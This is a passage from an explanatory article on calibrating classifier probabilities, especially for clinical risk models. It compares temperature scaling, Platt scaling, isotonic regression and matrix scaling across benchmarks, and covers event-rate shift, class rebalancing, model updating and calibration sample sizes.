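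The table shows the average change in each score, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Correction | Fitted parameters | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | −0.0018 | −0.0142 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 2 | −0.0026 | −0.0154 |
| Quadratic scaling | 3 | −0.0034 | −0.0181 |
| Isotonic regression | Set by the data | −0.0025 | +0.0909 |

Isotonic regression improved the Brier score about as much as Platt scaling did, but its probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 made log loss much worse. The advantage of Platt scaling over temperature scaling is less certain than it appears in the table, because a second version of temperature scaling, which includes a little smoothing, improved log loss by 0.0167, more than Platt scaling did.

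Berta and colleagues also ranked the methods on each dataset and tested whether their average ranks differed significantly. On log loss, quadratic scaling ranked significantly better than every other method. There was no significant difference between Platt scaling and temperature scaling, or between isotonic regression and no correction.

### Why a curve can fit better than a line

The normal-distribution argument for Platt scaling assumes that the base model's logits vary equally among patients with and without the event. Quadratic scaling drops that assumption. Let the logits z have mean μ₁ and variance s₁² among patients with the event, and mean μ₀ and variance s₀² among the others. A logistic regression produces normally distributed logits if the patients' measurements are jointly normal within each group, because a weighted sum of them is then normal too. With event rate π, Bayes' theorem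 gives

log odds = log(π/(1 − π)) + log(s₀/s₁) + (z − μ₀)²/(2s₀²) − (z − μ₁)²/(2s₁²)

Expanding the squares leaves z² multiplied by

1/(2s₀²) − 1/(2s₁²)

If the two variances are equal, the quadratic term is zero and Platt scaling is exactly right. Temperature scaling is right only if the constant term is also zero. If the variances differ, the correct map is a parabola on the logit scale.

For example, suppose 20% of patients have the event, their logits have mean 0 and variance 4, and the other patients' logits have mean −2 and variance 1. The corrected logit is then 0.375z² + 2z − 0.08, which changes the predictions like this:

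| Predicted risk | 1.8% | 6.5% | 11.9% | 50% | 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected risk | 11% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 48% | 91% |

Quadratic scaling raises the lowest prediction above the next two, so it can change the ranking of patients. This is correct in this invented population because the logits of patients with the event are so spread out that these patients make up a larger share of cases at the far low end than just above it. In a real dataset, only a few patients may have such low predictions, so the upturn may be due to chance.

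### Outcomes with several classes

With more classes, the same reasoning leads to matrix scaling if the classes have equal covariances, and otherwise to a quadratic map with K³ + K² + K parameters for K classes. Berta and colleagues did not try the quadratic map, which has 1,110 parameters for 10 classes, because it would overfit. Instead they looked for a way to make matrix scaling safe on small calibration sets.

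Their method, structured matrix scaling, starts with temperature scaling, which brings the logits of confident and cautious models to a similar scale. It then fits a matrix and intercepts to the rescaled logits by minimizing

log loss + (K/n) × ‖b‖² + (K/n) × ‖v‖² + (K(K − 1)/n) × ‖M‖²

Here n is the number of calibration cases, b holds the intercepts, v holds each class's departure from the common slope, and M holds the entries that connect different classes. The double bars with the exponent 2 mean the sum of the squared entries. With 10 classes and 500 calibration cases, the penalty weights are 0.02 for b and v and 0.18 for M. With 50,000 cases they are a hundred times smaller. The penalties therefore keep all these parameters close to zero when data are scarce, which gives almost plain temperature scaling, but allow the whole matrix to be fitted when there is plenty of data.

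Berta and colleagues tuned these weights on 33 datasets, but the tuned weights did no better than the simple ones on 32 others. They then compared the methods on all 65 datasets with several classes, in 1,365 experiments.

| Correction | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0024 | −0.0148 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0032 | −0.0053 |
| Vector scaling, penalty depending on n | −0.0034 | −0.0174 |
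| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0018 | +0.0642 |
| Dirichlet calibration, fixed penalty | −0.0023 | −0.0089 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0046 | −0.0210 |

Matrix scaling with penalties was the best method, and the only one significantly better than all the others on log loss. Without a penalty, it made the predictions worse on almost half the datasets. This supports the case Kull and colleagues made for penalties in 2019, although their method, Dirichlet calibration, did less well. Berta and colleagues ran Dirichlet calibration with one fixed penalty because it was slow, though Kull and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty for each dataset.

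### A fault in the 2017 code

Berta and colleagues also measured the effect of the convergence fault in the temperature scaling code that Guo and colleagues released with their 2017 study and have since fixed. The effect was large enough to reverse the verdict on the method:

| Version of temperature scaling | Brier score, two classes | Log loss, two classes | Brier score, several classes | Log loss, several classes |
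|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released 2017 code | +0.0063 | +0.0043 | +0.0112 | +0.0278 |
| Corrected search, with smoothing | −0.0018 | −0.0167 | −0.0024 | −0.0148 |

The fault does not seem to have affected the results of the 2017 study. But any later study that used the old code and found temperature scaling harmful needs rechecking, particularly if it tested tabular data.

### CalArena

In May 2026 Berta and colleagues published CalArena, a much broader comparison with nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing one dataset with one model. The tabular experiments use the TabRepo predictions and predictions from 11 of the strongest recent tabular models on datasets from TabArena, a curated collection of tables. Several of these models are tabular foundation models, neural networks that are pretrained on simulated tables and predict for a new table without further fitting. The remaining experiments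 use image classifiers.

The main measure is post-hoc improvement, the score before correction minus the score after it, on the same test cases:

improvement = Brier score of the original predictions − Brier score of the corrected predictions

Apart from chance, a positive value reflects a lower calibration error, and the measure also penalizes any map that raises the refinement error.

CalArena combines results from many datasets by computing each method's win rate, which is the share of competing methods it beats on an experiment, averaged over all experiments. The uncorrected model counts as a competitor. With 20 competitors, a method that beats 12 of the other 19 on average has a win rate of 0.63. The win rate doesn't measure how large each win is, and it depends on which methods are compared, so an uncorrected model can reach 0.5 partly by beating the weakest corrections.

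| Yes-or-no benchmark | Experiments | Highest win rate | Uncorrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular models | 832 | about 0.6 | about 0.5 |
| Recent tabular models | 314 | above 0.7 | below 0.5 |
| Image models | 13 | above 0.8 | below 0.2 |

For classical tabular models, no method consistently beat leaving the predictions alone. The average improvements in the Brier score show the same contrast between tables and images:

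| Correction | Classical tabular | Recent tabular | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.0025 | 0.0321 |
| Spline calibration | 0.0035 | 0.0022 | 0.0285 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.0025 | 0.0317 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.0339 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 0.0030 | 0.0021 | 0.0260 |
| Venn-Abers prediction | 0.0028 | 0.0016 | 0.0348 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 | 0.0014 | 0.0281 |
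| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | 0.0015 | 0.0302 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.0108 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.0044 | −0.0030 | 0.0260 |

Quadratic scaling reduced the calibration error of classical tabular models by 0.0036 on average, which equals the calibration error of a model whose predicted risks are all wrong by 6 percentage points (0.06² = 0.0036). The best improvement on images corresponds to an error of nearly 19 points.

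The average improvement on tabular data has a 95% confidence interval of 0.0036 ± 0.0039, which implies that the improvement typically varied by about 0.02 around the mean, more than five times the mean. Some tabular models therefore need correction badly while many need none, and a researcher cannot use the average to determine whether a particular model needs it. The recent models gained from correction more consistently, but by even less.

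Tabular models probably need less correction because of how researchers train them. Training for most models in TabRepo stopped when log loss on held-out cases was lowest, so they had less chance to become overconfident than the image networks in the 2017 study. The image comparison is also small, with 13 experiments on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and its confidence intervals are wide.

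On problems with several classes, structured matrix scaling had the highest average win rate. It reached nearly 0.7 on classical tabular models, compared with below 0.5 for the uncorrected model, and nearly 0.95 on images, compared with below 0.2. On images, structured matrix scaling improved the Brier score by 0.052 and temperature scaling improved it by 0.041, while matrix scaling without a penalty worsened it by 0.101. For the recent tabular models, no method improved the Brier score by more than 0.0003 on average.

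CalArena tests ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, separately. Ensemble temperature scaling won almost every comparison there, but it improved the Brier score by only 0.0042, compared with 0.0032 for plain temperature scaling. Equal-count histogram binning, fitted to each class separately, lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points.

Ordinary machine learning models worked poorly as calibration methods. XGBoost, trained to predict the outcome from the base model's probability, improved the Brier score of classical tabular models by only 0.0006. CatBoost did better after Berta and colleagues restricted it to shallow trees and forced its output to rise with the original prediction. The benchmark runs every method with fixed settings, so it may underrate methods that depend on tuning.

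### How the measure changes the winner

CalArena's recommendations would have been nearly the opposite if it had ranked methods by ECE. On classical tabular models, histogram binning with equal counts reduced ECE more than any other method but came last on the Brier score. Quadratic scaling came first on the Brier score and 13th on ECE. Binning matches the frequencies used to compute ECE, but it also erases differences between patients that ECE does not measure.

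In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) ranked 21 uncorrected classifiers by a variant of the ECE. The one with the best average rank predicts the overall event rate for every case.

*Calibration Meets Reality* (Sinaga and Nair, 2025) makes the strongest recent argument for isotonic regression, mainly on the basis of ECE and simulated data. Its simulation has 1,000 cases with ten measurements, and the outcome is "yes" whenever the first two add up to more than 1, so every case has a true probability of 0 or 1. The ideal calibration map is therefore a single jump from 0 to 1, which isotonic regression can reproduce and Platt scaling's sigmoid can only approximate. For a logistic regression on those two measurements, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.146 to 0.050 and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.009. Real patients with the same measurements often have different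 outcomes, so a map that jumps from 0 to 1 would rarely suit them.

Even in the simulation, the evidence for isotonic regression is weaker than the paper suggests. The text reports that isotonic regression had the lowest ECE in 18 of 20 conditions, but the results table has ten conditions, and isotonic regression had the lowest ECE in seven of them. The uncorrected model had the lowest in the other three. For a random forest on all ten measurements, isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt scaling (0.034 against 0.045) but a higher log loss (0.113 against 0.104).

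On a real dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, Platt scaling had a lower ECE than isotonic regression for all five classifiers. The differences were at most 0.012, and the Brier scores agreed to within about 0.001. These results do not favour either method, because with around 200 test cases in each run, chance alone produces an ECE of roughly 0.05, about what both methods achieved. Correction did help some models, with Platt scaling reducing the ECE of a neural network from 0.226 to 0.040, but neither method helped the random forest.

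### How the base model changes the winner

Manokhin and Grønhaug compared Platt scaling, isotonic regression, beta calibration, Venn-Abers prediction and Pearsonify on the 30 yes-or-no datasets in TabArena. They did not test temperature scaling. Venn-Abers prediction reduced log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Isotonic regression raised log loss slightly and Pearsonify raised it a lot. Beta calibration helped most often, in 67% of cases, while Platt scaling helped in half.

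These averages mix very different classifiers. Nearest neighbours and naive Bayes often had a higher log loss than the constant prediction, so almost any correction could improve them greatly. CatBoost, the foundation model TabICL and the explainable boosting machine, three of the strongest models, ranked better on log loss without correction. But TabPFN, another foundation model, gained from beta calibration.

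Some of the harm to strong models may come from having less training data rather than from the calibration maps. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration cases out of the training data, so each corrected model learned from fewer cases than the uncorrected one. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate this effect from that of the calibration maps. In CalArena, the base model is the same before and after correction, and beta calibration and Platt scaling on logits both improved the recent models slightly. On a small dataset, though, setting cases aside for calibration can hurt the model, and a fair comparison should include that effect.

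In CalArena, Platt scaling improved recent tabular models by 0.0025 when fitted to logits but by only 0.0005 when fitted to probabilities. A sigmoid fitted to probabilities cannot leave a well-calibrated model unchanged. If Manokhin and Grønhaug fitted Platt scaling to probabilities, that would explain why it did so much worse than beta calibration.

Class weighting causes a different problem. It makes errors on the rarer class count for more during training. Many developers use it when events are uncommon. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, tested it on 7,043 customers of a telephone company, 26.5% of whom had cancelled their contracts. The calibration set was a fifth of the training data, about 1,130 customers. The table gives the average ECE over 15 random splits.

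| Base model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Random forest | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Extra trees | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| Balanced random forest | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| CatBoost | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.040 | 0.033 |

Temperature scaling did not help any of the five models, and it made the three worst-calibrated ones worse. Roy's explanation is that class weighting pushes the predictions into two clusters, which a single temperature cannot correct. A simpler explanation is that weighting raises the predicted risks overall, and temperature scaling has no intercept to lower them. Platt scaling, which has an intercept, removed about two thirds of the error in the two worst-calibrated models.

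Roy concludes that isotonic regression is the best default for such models. In the table, however, it does only slightly better than Platt scaling on the two worst-calibrated models. The table also reports only ECE, which doesn't show the harm from isotonic regression predicting probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Platt scaling worsened the two models that were already well calibrated, as expected if the sigmoid was fitted to probabilities.

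Kull and colleagues had found that temperature scaling suits neural networks better than boosted trees. This is consistent with its weaker results on tabular data, where most models are not neural networks.

### How the number of cases changes the winner

Berta and colleagues split their 104 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes into five groups of about 21 by number of calibration cases. Temperature, Platt and quadratic scaling did about equally well in the groups with few cases. Quadratic scaling did better than the other two as the number of cases grew, so its lead in the overall averages comes mostly from the larger datasets. Its extra parameters bring no clear benefit on small ones. For outcomes with several classes, structured matrix scaling, which has adjustable penalties, had the best average rank in every size group. CalArena's rankings pool datasets of all sizes.

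Few of these comparisons include very small datasets. TabArena excludes tables with fewer than 500 rows. Manokhin and Grønhaug's five-fold design would leave 400 rows of a 500-row table to share between training and calibration. Sinaga and Nair included real datasets of 569, 351 and 208 rows. On the smallest, where the task is to tell mines from rocks by sonar, isotonic regression cut a random forest's ECE by 73%, while correction made a neural network worse. Each test fold had only about 42 cases, too few for a reliable ECE. Across the four real datasets other than the German loans, the uncorrected model was best in 36% of combinations of classifier and dataset.

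The size groups also count cases and not events, so a dataset in one of the larger groups may still contain few events.

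## Why can temperature scaling fail on a clinical risk model?

Adding an intercept to temperature scaling brought only a small average gain in the tabular benchmarks, but these averages include many models that needed hardly any correction. Temperature scaling cannot fully correct a clinical model that overestimates every patient's risk, however large the calibration set.

### A predicted risk of 50% never moves

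Temperature scaling leaves a risk of 50% unchanged, because its logit is 0. A temperature above 1 moves all other risks towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it, so no temperature can lower a risk of 20% and a risk of 80% at the same time.

Suppose a model gives every patient twice the correct odds of the event. A predicted risk of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, so the correct odds are 2 to 1, a risk of 67%. The table shows what happens to three predictions.

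| | Prediction of 20% | Prediction of 50% | Prediction of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct risk | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| After scaling with T = 0.667 | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| After scaling with T = 1.11 | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| After lowering every logit by 0.69 | 11% | 33% | 67% |

A temperature of 0.667 corrects the 20% prediction but raises the 80% prediction, which should be lower. If the three predictions are equally common, the temperature with the lowest log loss is 1.11. It reduces log loss only from 0.585 to 0.584 and moves the 20% prediction the wrong way, to 22%. Subtracting ln 2 (0.69) from every logit halves every patient's odds, which corrects all three predictions and reduces log loss to 0.541.

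If the event is rare and every prediction is below 50%, a temperature below 1 lowers every risk, but it reduces the odds by a larger factor for low risks than for high ones. Suppose a model overestimates the odds twofold, predicting 2%, 5% and 20% when the correct risks are 1.0%, 2.6% and 11.1%. A temperature of 0.81 corrects the 5% prediction but changes the 2% to 0.8% and the 20% to 15.3%. The predictions are now closer to the correct risks but too spread out, so the model has become overconfident.

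### Overconfidence when the event is rare

When the event is rare, temperature scaling usually fails even if overconfidence is the model's only fault. A model fitted to too few patients exaggerates the differences between them, so its predicted risks spread too widely around the event rate. Raising the temperature pulls those risks towards 50% rather than towards the event rate.

Logistic regression computes a patient's logit as a constant plus a weighted sum of the patient's measurements. Overfitting makes the weights too large, and the remedy is to shrink them and re-estimate the constant. Temperature scaling instead divides both the weights and the constant by T. If the measurements are centred on their averages, the constant is strongly negative for a rare event, so dividing it by a T above 1 raises every patient's predicted risk.

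Suppose a model predicts a risk of 1% for 450 patients, 3% for another 450 and 20% for 100. The 3% prediction is correct, but the model's calibration slope is 0.8, so the 1% prediction is too low and the 20% prediction is too high.

| Predicted risk | Correct risk | T = 1.25 | T = 0.99 | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 14.1% | 24.8% | 19.8% | 14.1% |

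A temperature of 1.25 corrects the slope, because 1/1.25 = 0.8, but it nearly doubles the predicted risk of the middle group. The temperature with the lowest log loss is 0.99, which changes almost nothing, so a researcher who fitted it could easily conclude that the model was not overconfident. Platt scaling on logits corrects all three groups with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.70.

### A new hospital with a different event rate

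Many clinical models predict risks that are too high or too low overall because the event rate has changed. The rate may be higher in university hospitals than in regional ones, and it also changes over time as referral patterns and treatments change. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where it is rarer.

Under one assumption, the size of the error follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds that a patient has a disease, given their symptoms and test results, are the odds before anyone examined the patient multiplied by a factor that depends on the findings. If patients with the disease have the same findings at both hospitals, and so do patients without it, this factor is the same. Only the starting odds differ. With event rate π₁ at the old hospital and π₂ at the new one,

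new logit = old logit + log(π₂/(1 − π₂)) − log(π₁/(1 − π₁))

This changes only the intercept. If a model is developed where a third of patients had the disease and used at a hospital where a fifth have it, its predicted odds are twice what they should be, as in the first example. The formula corrects this by lowering every logit by 0.69.

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) illustrates the label shift assumption with an outbreak, in which a disease becomes more common but still causes the same symptoms. The assumption is less natural when a model predicts a future event from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and blood pressure. A hospital may have more heart attacks because its patients are older, and a model that includes age already accounts for this.

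A 2002 method by Saerens and colleagues estimates the new event rate without any outcomes from the new hospital:

1. Start with the old event rate.
2. Correct all the new patients' predictions with the formula.
3. Take the average corrected prediction as the new event rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rate stops changing.

Adjusting a model's predictions to new class frequencies requires the predictions to be calibrated first. Alexandari and colleagues tried several calibration methods for this step and found that those with an intercept for each class worked best. Even when the test images had the same class frequencies as the calibration set, average predictions were further from the actual class shares after temperature scaling than after methods with intercepts.

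Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a similar correction on 30 medical image classification tasks. They made the class frequencies in the test data increasingly unequal, up to a ratio of 10 to 1. To adapt the calibration map, they weighted each class in the old calibration set by its expected frequency at the new site divided by its frequency in that set. Temperature scaling was not sufficient even with these weights, but adding intercepts to the weighted method kept the calibration error close to zero, even when the expected frequencies were slightly wrong.

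Adjusting for event rates can also make predictions worse. The coronary disease model that overestimated risk in Innsbruck came from centres where 31% of patients had the disease, compared with 44% in Innsbruck. The formula would therefore have multiplied the odds by 1.75, but the reported intercept of −1.04 implies that the odds needed to fall to about a third of their predicted value, so it is safer to check the formula against local outcomes.

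### Training data rebalanced on purpose

Some developers create an event-rate shift themselves. They worry that a model trained on few events will classify nearly everyone as low risk, so they equalize the numbers of patients with and without the event before training. Undersampling randomly discards patients without the event. Oversampling duplicates patients with the event. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial patients whose measurements lie between those of real patients with the event.

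van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tried all three on a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They developed it on 2,695 premenopausal women, 19% of whom had a malignant tumour, and tested it on 674 others. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without rebalancing. Calibration-in-the-large was 0.06 for logistic regression on the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after rebalancing, so the rebalanced models greatly overestimated the risk.

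The event-rate formula explains these numbers. Training on equal groups sets π₁ to 50%, whose logit is 0, so the correction is the logit of the real event rate. For a rate of 19.2% this is −1.44, close to what van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured. In their simulations, the median error was −2.1 or lower at an event rate of 10% and −4.5 or lower at 1%. The formula gives −2.20 and −4.60 for those rates.

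When a model is trained on equal numbers of patients with and without the event, a patient whose true risk equals the population's event rate gets a prediction of 50%, which no temperature can change.

Rebalancing did make the models better at detecting cancers at a risk threshold of 50%. On the original data, logistic regression found only 31% of the malignant tumours at that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 19.2% gave a similar improvement without distorting the risks. At thresholds of 30% or higher, using the rebalanced models to select women for treatment was worse than treating nobody, once unnecessary treatments were weighed against the cancers found.

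In the simulations, refitting only the intercept on the original training data brought the median error back to between −0.07 and 0.03. This doesn't correct the slope, though, and SMOTE in particular had left slopes below 1.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. No rebalancing method systematically improved the AUC, and the median Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The table compares the calibration intercepts for four of its models with the shift that the formula predicts for equal groups.

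| Outcome and model | Event rate | Predicted shift | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Elevated ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
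| Death in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The formula is nearly exact for logistic regression. For boosted trees, it works after undersampling but can fail badly after oversampling or SMOTE, probably because flexible models can fit the duplicated or artificial patients closely without raising the predicted risk of real patients as much. In the intensive care model, oversampling and SMOTE reduced the calibration slope from 0.87 to 0.66 and 0.71, respectively. Correcting such a model requires adjusting the slope as well as the intercept.

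In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) applied the formula to boosted trees trained with SMOTE on five public datasets. The ECE was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing the measurements of patients with the event as well as their number, which violates the formula's assumption.

Liu also reports that on a dataset with 34 events in 2,417 cases, undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. He attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, because another sample of that size gave 0.397. But half the cases in both samples were events, so the increase could come from the small size, the wrong event rate, or both.

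The effect of class weighting depends on the model, although in principle it should act like oversampling, because counting an event 24 times adds the same amount to the loss as 24 copies of it. In Liu's tree models, weighting raised the average ECE only from 0.052 to 0.058, whereas Roy's CatBoost model had an ECE of 0.113. The trees in Liu's random forests had no depth limit. The leaves of such trees mostly contain cases of one class, so they predict 0 or 1 whatever the weights.

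*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) summarizes simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which models developed on the original data were always at least as well calibrated as models developed on rebalanced data, and recalibration could not always repair the latter. None of the 71 empirical studies of SMOTE in the review reported a calibration measure, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### How clinical statisticians update a model

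Clinical statisticians had a correction with an intercept long before temperature scaling. They call it logistic recalibration, which is Platt scaling on logits, and they trace its regression of outcomes on predicted logits to David Cox's 1958 paper. *From No-Show Prediction to Operational Action* (Burlea, Buzea and colleagues, 2026) uses the two names interchangeably.

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers of advice on what to do when an existing model performs poorly on new patients. The advice describes a series of steps, each of which fits more parameters and needs more data than the one before.

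| Update | Fitted numbers | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0 | Nothing |
| Refit the intercept | 1 | Risks too high or too low overall |
| Refit the intercept and slope | 2 | Also risks too extreme or too close together |
| Refit the model | One per predictor, plus an intercept | Also predictors whose effects have changed |

Temperature scaling is not in this sequence, although it also has only one parameter. Machine learning researchers adjust the slope, while clinical statisticians start with the intercept, because the two groups usually have different errors to correct. Guo and colleagues drew their calibration and test cases from the same collections, whereas a clinical model is often applied in a hospital or year in which its average prediction is wrong.

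Researchers can choose a step with a closed testing procedure developed by Vergouwe and colleagues. They first test whether the refitted model fits the new data significantly better than the original, and keep the original if it does not. Otherwise, they compare the refitted model with a version that has only a new intercept, then with one that has a new intercept and slope. They use the first of these versions that the refitted model does not significantly outperform.

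Refitting the intercept and refitting the slope can each improve a model's predictions. For a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy, *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports a calibration-in-the-large of 1.805, so the predicted odds were about six times too low. Refitting the intercept brought it to −0.045, but the slope was still wrong until the researchers refitted both. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes an overfitted model for pregnancies whose location is uncertain. On patients from a later period, the Brier score fell from 0.172 to 0.165 with new intercepts, to 0.158 with new slopes as well, and to 0.157 after a full refit.

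The last step can also do harm. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, updated a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant every quarter from 2010 to 2015. Mortality had fallen from 17.8% in the development period to 13.2%. They used about 456 patients and 60 deaths for each update and tested it on the next quarter's patients.

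| Quarterly update | Fitted numbers | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing | Up to 15 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Refitting the whole model from 60 deaths produced very overconfident predictions. Closed testing chose a full refit five times, which probably explains its poor result. Refitting the slope as well as the intercept did not clearly help with one quarter of data. With two years of data for each update, the calibration slope was 0.92 after refitting both and 0.80 after refitting only the intercept, but the Brier scores were still equal.

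A new intercept can go out of date. Burlea and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on 42,626 dental appointments from September and October 2019 and tested it on appointments from the next two months. The average predicted risk of a missed appointment was 38.1%, but patients missed 43.8%. The calibration set was large, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

### The case for a single fitted number

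Omitting the intercept is reasonable if about half the patients have the event, the calibration patients come from the same population as future ones, and the model's only fault is that it exaggerates differences between patients. The dental appointments example shows why a nearly balanced outcome is not enough by itself.

The best argument for temperature scaling is that it fits one parameter, so its fit varies less from sample to sample than a two-parameter fit. Berta and colleagues stress this trade-off because calibration sets are usually small. The advantage can look large when events are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with predictions of 1%, 3% and 20%, if the predictions are correct, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.06 for temperature scaling and 0.14 for Platt scaling.

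But temperature scaling achieves this precision by assuming that a risk of 50% needs no correction, which makes the many patients with very low risks informative about the slope. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated slope is precise but misleading. In that example, it was 1.01 when the correct slope was 0.8. If the logits are spread evenly around zero, adding an intercept does not make the slope less certain, so temperature scaling improves precision little.

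When the data support only one fitted number, refitting the intercept is usually the better choice for a model that has moved to a new hospital. For new patients from the development population, Van Calster and colleagues note that the average prediction will match the event rate, so the slope matters more. A single fitted T can then pull the risks towards the event rate π instead of towards 50%:

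new logit = logit(π) + (old logit − logit(π))/T

With π = 3% and T = 1.25, this corrects all three groups in the example. It still fits only one number on the calibration set, because the event rate comes from the whole development set.

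## How many cases does it take to fit and check a calibration map?

Correcting a clinical model's calibration usually means adjusting an intercept and often a slope as well. Researchers estimate these from patients with known outcomes, of whom only a few dozen may have had the event. The number of patients needed depends on how badly the base model is miscalibrated, how flexible the calibration map is and how many of the patients had the event. Checking a map usually takes more patients than fitting one, and expected calibration error (ECE) is an especially poor check in small samples.

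### What each fitted number costs

Suppose the calibration map adds a number a to every patient's logit zᵢ and changes nothing else. The corrected risk is pᵢ = σ(zᵢ + a), and the log-likelihood of the outcomes yᵢ in the calibration set is

ℓ(a) = Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Its first derivative is Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ), so the best a makes the predicted number of events equal the observed number. Its second derivative is −Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. The standard error of a is one over the square root of that sum:

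SE(a) = 1/√(Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) ≈ 1/√(n × p(1 − p))

The approximation holds when all predictions lie near a common risk p. With 100 patients and a risk of 10%, the standard error is 1/√9 = 0.33. The logit of 10% is −2.20, so refitting a model that was already correct will usually give a logit between −2.85 and −1.54, or a risk between 5.5% and 17.6%.

| Calibration patients | Events | Standard error of the intercept | 95% range for a true risk of 10% |
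|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.33 | 5.5% to 17.6% |
| 500 | 50 | 0.15 | 7.7% to 13.0% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.07 | 8.8% to 11.4% |

For a rare event, 1 − p is close to 1, so the standard error is roughly one over the square root of the number of events. At a risk of 3%, about 310 patients give the same precision as 100 patients at 10%, and about 1,550 match 500 patients at 10%.

The slope is about as hard to estimate as the intercept. Its standard error is roughly that of the intercept divided by the standard deviation of the logits. If that standard deviation is 1, the event rate is 10% and the true slope is 1, the estimate can range from 0.35 to 1.65 with 100 patients, and from 0.71 to 1.29 with 500.

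The variance of a calibration map is how much it would change if it were fitted to a different sample of patients. A map can also have bias, which is the miscalibration that no map of its form can remove. For maps fitted by maximum likelihood, variance raises log loss on new patients by about k/(2n) on average, compared with the best map of the same form, where k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of calibration patients.

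No single number of patients is enough for every model, as two examples from the previous section show. The first model predicted risks of 20%, 50% and 80%, each with twice the true odds, and the right intercept lowered its log loss by 0.044. Estimating that intercept from n patients adds about 1/(2n) to the log loss, so fitting it gives a net improvement with as few as 12 patients. The second model had an event rate of about 3% and a calibration slope of 0.8, and its miscalibration added only 0.0013 to the log loss. Platt scaling estimates both an intercept and a slope, which adds about 1/n, so it improves this model only from about 770 patients, some 26 of them with the event. Temperature scaling adds half as much error but removes almost none of the 0.0013, so a larger calibration set doesn't help it. These formulas are only a rough guide with so few events.

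The same reasoning gives a rule for the intercept. If the model's logits are off by δ, leaving them alone adds about δ² × p(1 − p)/2 to the expected log loss per patient. Fitting a new intercept adds the same amount when δ equals the intercept's standard error, so refitting helps, on average, when the true shift is larger than that. With 100 patients and an event rate of 10%, a new intercept is worth fitting only if the model's average prediction is above about 13.4% or below about 7.4%. With 500 patients, the limits are 11.4% and 8.7%.

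Isotonic regression has little bias, because it can follow any rising curve, but its variance falls slowly as the number of patients, n, grows. When the true curve rises smoothly, the squared error of isotonic regression shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), compared with 1/n for a map with a fixed number of parameters, such as Platt scaling. Leaving aside any bias, eight times as many patients cut the error of isotonic regression to a quarter and the error of Platt scaling to an eighth. A penalty can reduce the variance of a flexible map, as it does in spline calibration.

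### Learning curves for Platt scaling and isotonic regression

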